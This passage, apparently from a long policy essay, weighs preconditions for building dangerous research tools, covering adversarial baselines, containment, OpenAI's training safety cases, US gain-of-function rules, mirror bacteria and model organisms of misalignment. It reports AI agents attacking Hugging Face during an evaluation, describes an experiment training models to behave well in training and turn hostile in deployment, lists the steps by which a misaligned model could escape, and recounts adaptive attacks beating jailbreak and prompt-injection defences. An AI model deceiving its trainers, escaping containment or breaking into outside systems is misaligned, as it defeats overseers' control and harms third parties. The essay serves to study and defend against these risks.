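*A funded adversarial baseline* means money and staff time that the team has set aside for the comparison and cannot quietly move to the tool. Evidence would include a budget line, a list of the attacks to be tuned, the name of the person who will tune them, and a written statement, made in advance, of how large an improvement would matter. An intention to compare later is not enough. How strong the baseline has to be is a technical question, but before any technical work begins, a team can check whether it has funded one.

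None of the company policies, templates and guides cited here makes a funded adversarial baseline a condition of building, though a laboratory or funder may have such a rule in an internal document. Karnofsky comes closest, saying that developers should give experienced researchers the time and resources to get the best possible performance out of a model they are testing. He says existing company commitments reflect this principle. But it applies to testing a model that already exists, and does not require a team to delay building until it can afford the test. BlueDot's advice covers whole projects but does not mention a baseline.

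Evidence of *containment* has to come from tests, because a design diagram shows only what the team meant to build. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after July 2026, when its agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. The company now isolates these models in several layers and has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be separated from. A small group can run a simpler test, in which a harmless program tries to contact an outside machine. The group confirms that the attempt fails and is logged, and repeats the test after every change to the setup. For a molecule generator, containment mostly means controlling who can open the output files.

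*A defender ready to use the result* is a named person at an organisation that can change the software, screening system or other target the tool might show to be weak. That person should have agreed to receive the findings and said what form would be useful. The DNA companies that worked with Wittmann and colleagues on their patches would have met this condition. A general security mailbox would not, because nobody behind it has promised to act. BlueDot warns that useful findings do not reach defenders automatically, and that a dual-use tool used only by bad actors is worse than no tool.

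*A named decision-maker* can refuse permission and has to put the reasons in writing. The evidence is a signed and dated decision, ideally from someone whose next publication does not depend on the outcome. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. A four-person team cannot copy this structure, but it can ask a colleague outside the project to sign.

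A *stopping rule* states in advance what would make the team stop, and how quickly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system raises a concern. If the alert suggests a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The rule is clear enough for an outsider to check, but it leaves up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause, which is a long time for a program that acts at machine speed. A research team also needs scientific stopping points, such as ending the project if the baseline has already answered its question.

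### An invented example with ten researcher-months

In an example with invented numbers, a team of four has funding for 10 researcher-months and wants to build a program that attacks a certain kind of software defence. They estimate that a proper baseline will take 4 researcher-months, containment 2 and notifying defenders 1, which leaves 3 for the tool.

Now suppose the funder declines to pay for the baseline, so the team has only 6 researcher-months. Containment, notification and the tool still take exactly 6, so the team could build the same tool in the same time and stay within its budget. This makes the baseline very easy to cut, but without it the team couldn't tell whether it had learned anything from the tool.

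| Plan | Baseline | Containment | Notifying defenders | Coordination | Tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full funding | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Build without a baseline | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Narrow the tool | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Find a partner | 0 (partner spends 4) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Drop the tool | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A build gate rules out the second plan and allows the others. The team might narrow the tool by studying one defence instead of several, which would reduce the resources needed for both the baseline and the tool. Containment and notification would still need the same resources, so their share of the budget would rise from 30% to half. Narrowing works only if the team can make something worthwhile in the remaining month.

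A partner might be a laboratory that already maintains well-tuned attacks and would run the comparison in exchange for joint credit. It would have less reason to test the new tool leniently. The arrangement takes time to organise, and it raises the chance of a leak because more people would know how the tool works.

If neither plan is practical, the team should drop the tool. It could instead measure how well current defences hold up against methods that attackers already have, with 4 researcher-months for tuning existing attacks, 1 for a simpler isolated setup and 1 for reporting to defenders. This project needs no new attack and might be the most useful one.

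The plan should also cover overruns. If the fully funded baseline takes 6 researcher-months instead of 4, only 1 is left for the tool, and the team will be tempted to take time from containment. A stopping rule could require the team to go back to the decision-maker once it has spent the planned 4 months on the baseline.

### How the code follows the same conditions

The team can apply these conditions to its repository, which holds a program's code and the full history of changes to it. The simplest measure is to keep the new tool in a private repository, separate from the baseline attacks and the scoring programs. If they share a repository, the team will have trouble publishing the harmless parts later, because deleted files usually remain in the history. The tool's repository also makes the build gate visible, because it stays empty until the decision-maker has signed. After that, only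 people on a written list can open it.

A second reviewer then has to approve every change, after checking the code for errors and comparing the change with the threat model. If a change lets the tool attack a new kind of target or weakens its isolation, the reviewer sends it back to the decision-maker. Common code-hosting services can block any change that lacks a second approval, but an administrator can turn this requirement off. In a team of four, the rule is much better at preventing hasty changes than at stopping a colleague who is determined to get around it.

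The release checklist depends on how the tool performed against the baseline and whether defenders have acted. For the imagined team it might look like this:

| Result against the baseline | State of the defence | What the team may share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid comparison yet | Any | Nothing |
| Tool performs no better | Any | Results and scoring programs; the tool too, if it does not make attacks easier for beginners |
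| Tool performs better | Repair widely installed | Results and scoring programs; the tool after a further review |
| Tool performs better | No repair, or few have installed it | Summary results and scoring programs only |

The qualification about beginners is needed because the adversarial baseline measures what an attack can do when experts use it. A new tool may be no stronger than the best existing attack but much easier to use, so it could still let unskilled attackers do far more than they could without it. The team has to check its counterfactual baseline separately before it treats an unimpressive result as permission to publish.

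The first row gives the team a practical reason to finish the baseline, since the team may not publish anything without one. The same checklist should apply when the team sends a copy to a journal's reviewer or a new collaborator, because both are small releases.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a similar gate for AI models, under which a developer would publish a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. The paper found no commonly adopted standard for such evidence, and one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A team that wants a release gate will therefore probably have to write most of the criteria itself.

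### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed applying much the same reasoning to the training of its largest models. The proposal borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies prepare safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers should be able to justify decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy it, counting design, training and fine-tuning as development.

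OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement reported in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that older company frameworks focused on deploying finished models. He said OpenAI now writes safety cases before major runs of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly says that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

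OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation will be hard, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve. The technical part covers how to train a model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI says developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions, and attack their own isolated environments using versions of the model saved partway through training.

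The last of these works much like an adversarial baseline for containment, since the containment has to withstand the strongest attacker the company has. However, the finished model may be more capable than any saved version used in the test. Repeating the test during training reduces this difference but cannot eliminate it.

OpenAI also specified who may stop a run. According to 卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for weaknesses in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

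The stopping rule is stricter than the one from August, under which staff were expected to pause a run if they could not clear an alert in time. Under the new guidelines, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set period, for example because the person on call is asleep.

These guidelines contain most of the preconditions a small project would need, but two are missing or incomplete. They do not require a comparison to show that a run will teach the company something valuable, presumably because OpenAI expects to use the resulting model anyway. They also have no close equivalent to the precondition that a defender be waiting for the findings, although OpenAI would notify affected outsiders quickly after a serious incident. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. By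 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use and then to public release.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi called the proposal a good aspirational list but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would give more people a veto, including technical staff and the board. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, because a blocked escape shows that the model tried and that one fewer safeguard stood between it and the outside world.

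### The cost to small laboratories

Critics can fairly object that such rules are much easier for rich laboratories to follow. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and that the company's security upgrades caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI can bear this, but a poorer team might give up on a useful defensive project if preconditions take up 7 of its 10 researcher-months, as they do in the invented example.

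The usual answer is to make the requirements proportionate to the danger. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers whose models are not among the most capable, starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. A research group could similarly use a few such tests to show that a prototype is too weak to need elaborate containment. This works well for weak tools, but a small group with a strong tool still has to meet all the requirements.

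Sharing baselines can reduce the work for each team. If one laboratory spends 4 researcher-months building a baseline and five teams use it, the average is 0.8 researcher-months per team, plus any time needed to adapt it. Funders could also pay for the baseline separately, so that a team would gain nothing by leaving it out. However, shared baselines become outdated as attacks improve, so someone has to keep funding updates.

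Preconditions also exclude some groups deliberately. A biology laboratory without suitable containment should not handle the most dangerous pathogens, however good its scientists are. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the US rules for such work. The same principle is reasonable for a self-spreading program, but much harder to defend for a tool that only demonstrates known flaws with harmless payloads.

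Large companies make a similar complaint about their own competitors. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it asks for shared standards that would not penalise caution. Karnofsky discusses an escape clause that lets a company abandon its commitments if a less careful rival is close to overtaking it. A research team has little use for such a clause, because a rival's haste does not make the team's own laboratory safer.

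### Whether checklists become ritual

People can also satisfy a checklist without reducing any danger. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticizes proposals on these grounds that would halt an AI company's work whenever outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pressed them to let work continue, and companies would probably carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval.

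His argument is strong for the most capable general models but weaker for a narrow research tool. A team can test whether its sandbox blocks a harmless program, and show that it has paid for a baseline, without a theory of how intelligent systems behave. The threat model is the precondition most likely to become a formality, because no experiment can show that it covers every threat. thezvi has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which rely on people listing the risks that remain.

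Westover also says that blocking only dangerous deployments comes too late, like braking only when a car is near the edge of a cliff. Thieves could steal a company's research ideas even if it never built a dangerous model. Both points support conditions that apply before work starts, provided they include security.

A team can make it harder for preconditions to become a ritual by deciding in advance what result would count as failing each one and who will look for it. OpenAI's dissent report is useful for this reason, though its author still works for the company. In November 2026 OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to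 remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions. thezvi considers the assessors well chosen but their access narrower than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Outside checks are of limited use if the measurements are private. OpenAI wants to base shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the published values come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist also acknowledges that laboratories would have trouble comparing their values, and that the measure does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

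The simplest sign that preconditions are working is that they sometimes stop or delay a project people wanted to continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The pause delayed valuable work, although OpenAI imposed it only after the attack on Hugging Face. A small team can record every proposal that its preconditions changed, postponed or ended. If the list is still empty after several risky projects, the team should suspect that its conditions are too easy to meet.

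## The view that some tools should not be built

Supporters of the third view think a few tools should stay unbuilt even if a team meets every precondition. They mean tools that could cause catastrophic and irreversible harm, and whose danger might never arise unless somebody built them.

The comparison V > (p₁ − p₀) × H helps explain why they single these tools out. If nobody else is likely to create the danger, p₀ is close to zero, so almost nothing is subtracted from p₁. If H is enormous, even a tiny p₁ matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory working on an enhanced virus has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Most people would call that laboratory very safe, but it would cause an expected 1,000 deaths a year.

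Better containment would lower the risk, but the laboratory could hardly prove that it had. If laboratories of one type have worked a total of n years without an escape, that record alone shows with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance of an escape from each is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 laboratory-years without an escape. Engineers can test filters and locks separately, but people still have to use them properly. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, cite an ethical argument that no mitigation can fully account for human error and systemic failures in such laboratories. Successful work also attracts imitators. If 20 laboratories each ran a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of causing a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic over 50 years would be about 9.5%.

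A team that declines to build a tool can change its mind later, but nobody can recall an organism that is already spreading. By waiting, the team gives up what it would have learned, which could be a great deal if the danger is coming anyway. In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) distinguishes between natural and enhanced viruses for this reason. He thinks refusing to study Ebola and other natural viruses would be a dereliction of duty because they already kill people, but he opposes making viruses more dangerous in the laboratory.

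Virologists who defend some of these experiments say they help explain how viruses evolve and cause disease. If nature could produce the same mutations, p₀ is not zero and the knowledge might save lives. Gillum and colleagues report that some scientists expect many of the same benefits from less hazardous organisms, while others warn that these substitutes often fail to reproduce important features, such as how infectious a virus is or how long it persists.

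### From review to prohibition in US biology

The US government spent about two decades reviewing dangerous pathogen research before deciding to stop funding some of it altogether. In 2004 a National Research Council committee recommended reviewing certain "experiments of concern", and federal policies of 2012 and 2014 set up oversight of dual-use research. By then the two bird flu studies had shown that scientists could make the virus spread through the air between mammals. In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

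The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued rules for deciding whether to fund such experiments. Klotz and Koblentz, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

In May 2024 the White House extended special review to more experiments, partly because of concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that the government would scrutinize work on extinct pathogens most closely but did not forbid it. That October, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop on the new policy for 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's aims but found its key terms unclear, and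 one said that the people responsible "literally don't know how to apply this".

President Trump rescinded the policy in May 2025 with Executive Order 14292, just before it was due to take effect. The order called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and for a replacement policy. Reason (2025) reported that Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), argued at the signing that such research does not protect anyone from pandemics and could cause one through a leak. NIH suspended funding for the affected projects in June, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. The replacement policy missed its deadlines. The White House approved it on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July.

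### What the July 2026 policy prohibits and requires

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) rests on the claim that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". A project counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two tests. First, it has to seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes with a biological agent:

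1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent

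Second, the project must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that sends enough people to hospital to impair the health system. Serious damage to agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment also counts. These tests can apply to any harmful microbe and to toxins derived from living things, whereas earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens.

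| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which could produce one of the seven outcomes | Allowed only after an independent body reviews it to ensure it does not meet the full definition |
| Research in countries of concern, or abroad with institutions or people of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |

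Before applying for funding, the lead scientist must decide whether a project meets either gain-of-function definition and attest to the answer in writing. If it might, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the project, they also write a risk mitigation plan. Unlike ordinary preconditions, this plan must rule out dangerous gain-of-function research by changing the experiments, so doing the forbidden experiment in a better laboratory would not qualify.

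A single government-wide review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides. The body can also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists said their work was not covered. The institution checks each funded project at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

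A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. New awards must also tie compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, so a false attestation could lead to a fraud case.

The ban is less absolute than the opening claim suggests. According to a footnote to the definition, deciding whether the ban applies involves weighing a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. The rule about stopping within 24 hours is also based on the assumption that scientists will sometimes unexpectedly create a dangerous agent. Until they notice, only containment protects anyone.

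The policy controls federal money but does not outlaw the experiments. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report privately funded work of this kind every year. A general ban would need a new law. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* argues for such a law because a later president could easily reverse an executive order.

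Purely computational research is also exempt, even if its purpose is to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of federal agencies will monitor such work instead. A team could therefore use federal money to build a model that designs more transmissible viruses, but not to make the viruses. This fits Moulange and colleagues' argument for regulating mostly at stages other than a tool's development. The strictest US rule in this field generally does not stop people from building biological design software, although a digital design is much easier to copy than a virus.

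### The dispute over where the ban stops

In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter controls, who says agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) complained that the distinction between "dangerous" and "potential" gain-of-function research is ambiguous and that the penalties are high.

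The earlier suspensions give these critics some evidence. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of Reardon's article, reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 would stay paused. About half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous new outbreak. Some of the others study antibodies without using a pathogen directly. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension would continue until the review body and detailed guidance were in place, and gives deadlines of 90 and 120 days for them.

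Another objection is that prohibiting research could weaken preparedness. Allen Segal of ASM said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argued in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that completely ending gain-of-function funding would undermine the main defence against new infections. The policy, however, prohibits only the work it classes as dangerous.

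Wain-Hobson complains that critics often confuse dangerous gain-of-function research with the ordinary kind. He challenges them to name one case in which the dangerous kind helped develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. This is a fair challenge to anyone who justifies such experiments by their medical products, but it does not show that the experiments have no scientific value.

On the day the policy was released, before these objections appeared, HHS said that the policy preserves research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. ASPR (2026), the department's preparedness office, wrote that the policy is "not intended to impede" basic or applied research. These statements do little to help a scientist who cannot tell whether a project is allowed and could lose five years of funding by guessing wrong. Bhattacharya made a stronger case for the review body, arguing that agencies should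 no longer judge the safety of projects they want to fund.

Clearer definitions would settle some of these disputes. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (September 2026) proposed objective criteria that expert and AI reviewers could use to apply the government's definition. Gronvall raised a further problem that criteria cannot solve, which is that scientists do experiments because they don't know what will happen. A ban based on outcomes works best when the dangerous outcome is the project's aim, as when someone sets out to make a virus more transmissible.

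The critics have a good case against the boundaries of this policy, particularly its coverage of treatable diseases and antibodies. They have shown much less about the few experiments central to it, which deliberately create something that could start a pandemic.

### Mirror bacteria

The argument against building fits mirror bacteria better than enhanced viruses, because nature is very unlikely to produce mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

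In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in a *Science* article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had earlier worked towards creating a mirror cell. They argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise mirror bacteria, because immune defences depend heavily on the shapes of molecules. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The scientists thought the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. Unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real, they recommended that nobody create them, even with built-in biological safeguards, and that funders refuse to support the attempt.

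It is harder to decide how early research toward a mirror bacterium should stop. Chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules, some of which could become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The 38 scientists did not ask to end that work. They suggested considering controls on some of the technologies that would help someone make a whole organism, so that several technical obstacles would remain, but they did not settle which ones. A working mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, is an obvious candidate. It would make mirror proteins much easier to produce for medicine, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.

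The July 2026 policy adopts the central recommendation for federally funded research, since a footnote classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the footnote as matching what many signatories of the *Science* article wanted. But the footnote mentions only creating the organism, not the steps towards it. Late steps would probably go to the review body if experts saw a realistic chance that they would lead to a mirror organism, but work on single molecules probably would not go to review.

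No government had passed a law against mirror life by the time of Reardon's report, according to Huxiu, and some scientists still considered a ban premature. Their concern is reasonable if a ban would also stop work on useful molecules. A ban covering only the organism would disrupt little research now, because nobody can make one and few laboratories depend on the work. It would be harder to introduce once research groups and companies had invested in the field.

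### Misaligned models made for study

AI researchers also sometimes create what they fear in order to study it. The anonymous forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* defined the AI equivalent as giving a system abilities that "no sane person wants", such as knowing whether it is being tested or used in the real world. It also asked how anyone could test a method for detecting such abilities without building some of them. One commenter suggested naming the particular functions that are dangerous, such as finding unknown software flaws. Another observed that all technology gives matter new functions, so each function should be judged by how dangerous it is. Judging specific functions is more useful, because a team cannot estimate p₁ or H from the "gain-of-function" label alone.

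The best-known proposal of this kind is *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which a team at Anthropic wrote in 2023. Biologists use fruit flies and mice as model organisms, simple stand-ins for what they want to understand. The team proposed making misaligned AI models, which pursue goals their developers do not want. Researchers would first produce the separate ingredients of a serious failure, such as a bad goal, deception or awareness of being in training, and later combine them.

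One proposed experiment tests whether a model can behave well in training and change afterwards. The researchers instruct the model to pursue a hostile goal, such as telling users that it hates them. They label each conversation as training or deployment and tell the model what the labels mean. The model can reason in a private scratchpad that the training process never scores. Training rewards only helpful and harmless answers. The researchers then switch the label to deployment and see whether the hostile behaviour returns. If it does, they repeat the test but give the model less help, for example by making it work out for itself whether it is still in training.

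What the result shows depends on how much help the model had in becoming deceptive. If it deceives people after explicit instruction, the result shows only that deception is possible, but if it learns to deceive during ordinary training, or despite training meant to prevent it, that is evidence that the same thing could happen in a commercial product. Researchers can test their detection methods on either kind of model because they already know it is deceptive. A later reviewer of the proposal judged that this class of experiment had been very fruitful.

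Critics object that virologists use the same reasoning to justify gain-of-function research, arguing that creating a danger helps them learn how to stop it. The people who choose such work may be those who worry least about its risks, so they could underestimate them. The Anthropic team accepted that its research would involve building more dangerous models than would otherwise exist.

It replied that the models were too weak to do serious harm. In 2023 even the best models failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and survive without human help. The researchers would retrain existing models rather than create more capable ones, and the reply assumed that nobody would release the results. It also recommended doing the work early, with the smallest models that could show each failure. Other defenders add that when a weak model outwits a deliberately weak overseer, researchers learn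 something about stronger systems without making an escape more likely.

Misalignment also differs from mirror bacteria in that it may appear in ordinary training without anyone intending it. If it does, misaligned models are more like natural pathogens than mirror life, p₀ is well above zero, and refusing to study misalignment does not remove the danger. This defence of studying it is weaker for behaviour that appears only after heavy coaching, since companies might never produce that behaviour by accident.

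### The capability at which the reply weakens

Whether a model is too weak to escape depends on what it can do, and size is only a rough guide to that. To cause serious harm outside a laboratory, a misaligned model would have to get out of its test environment or persuade someone to help it. It would then need to obtain computing power elsewhere, copy itself there and avoid being shut down. A failure at any of these steps would probably stop it.

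In 2023 the Anthropic team could argue from the best models' failures. That argument no longer applies to the most capable systems, because researchers have built a prototype of a self-spreading AI program and OpenAI's agents have broken into an outside company's systems during a test. Neither case shows that a model could keep running on its own for long, but a team working with these systems can't assume that its model will stay inside the test environment.

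The reply weakens when the original model, before any training to misbehave, can complete one of the steps with ordinary tools, for instance by exploiting a real flaw in the kind of software that isolates it. The reply fails when the model can complete all the steps, even occasionally. Teams should test the original model because a version trained to deceive might hide its abilities. But retraining can add some ability, so teams also need a margin of safety, like the buffer Karnofsky recommends for if-then commitments.

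A team could turn this into a rule:

| What the original model can do in tests | What the team may do |
|---|---|
| Fails every step, even with tools and expert help | Train a misaligned version under the usual preconditions |
| Completes one or more steps but never the whole sequence | Train one only without internet access or powerful tools, in containment that the original model has failed to break |
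| Completes the whole sequence at least once | Do not train one; study a weaker model |

The last row has a scientific drawback. Some failures may appear only in highly capable models, and the Anthropic team acknowledged that researchers might not be able to demonstrate every risk early. The team suggested testing a series of increasingly capable models and using the trend to predict how stronger ones would behave, though such a prediction could miss a sudden change.

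Developers who already offer the original model to the public may object to the last row. They could argue that a misaligned copy on an isolated computer adds little danger when millions of people already use the original, and that studying the copy might reveal a fault in the public version. Their argument is strongest if the copy has no tools and the team deletes it after the experiment. It is much weaker if the copy can act on a network, because the team would be giving a hostile goal to a model known to be capable of escaping.

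## What makes an adversarial baseline strong, and what it costs

Supporters of all three views depend on tests with an attacker. The attack in such a test can be too weak without anyone noticing, because a failed attack looks the same whether the defence is good or the tester is careless. Researchers learned this mainly from image classifiers, programs that label pictures.

### Defences that failed a second test

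A change too small for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They have proposed many defences since 2013, but other researchers soon broke most of them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by interfering with the calculation that standard attack programs use to search for a classifier's mistakes, which hid the mistakes without removing them. After adapting their attacks, the researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. A strong test can also support a defence. One of the other two defences trains the classifier on adversarial examples, and that classifier still labelled 47% of the attacked pictures correctly, a result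 that did not contradict its makers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason: an attacker who can see inside the model does worse than one who cannot, random guessing finds mistakes that a directed search misses, or an attacker who may change the picture without limit sometimes fails. A team can check its own baseline for these signs before it trusts a low success rate.

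Almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Almost all the original papers had included attacks that their authors considered adaptive, but these were often attacks that had beaten an earlier defence and were reused without being adapted to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how people tested defences, not a lack of technology. They contacted the makers of all 13 defences, and everyone who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

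Makers of defences for language models then repeated the mistake. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, which make a model break its developer's rules, and prompt injections, which plant instructions in text that the model reads for a user. Most of the original papers had reported attack success close to zero, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two of them, a fixed set of known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adapted automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

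Nicholas Carlini worked on all three studies, so the evidence comes partly from one circle of unusually skilled attackers. The 13 defences were also chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the study cannot show what share of all defences would fail. Still, the defences' own makers accepted the results, which makes them hard to dismiss.

The 2020 and 2025 studies relied on existing attack methods, carefully adapted to each defence. They support the earlier point that a well-tuned baseline can make a new tool unnecessary.

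### What a strong baseline requires

The attack has to be adaptive. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises testers to work out why a defence might stop existing attacks and then change the attacks accordingly. Testers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, apart from secrets the defender can easily replace, such as an encryption key. They should also keep to the defence's stated limits. If its makers claim only that it resists small changes to a picture, defeating it with a large change does not refute that claim.

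Researchers disagree about how much of this work a program can do. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own tuning. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) described a program that partly automates the process. In tests on 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the leading automated tool on 10 models, and did about as well or better on the others. This is good evidence that automation can raise the minimum standard, but the comparison was with another program, so it does not show that the new one can replace a skilled person.

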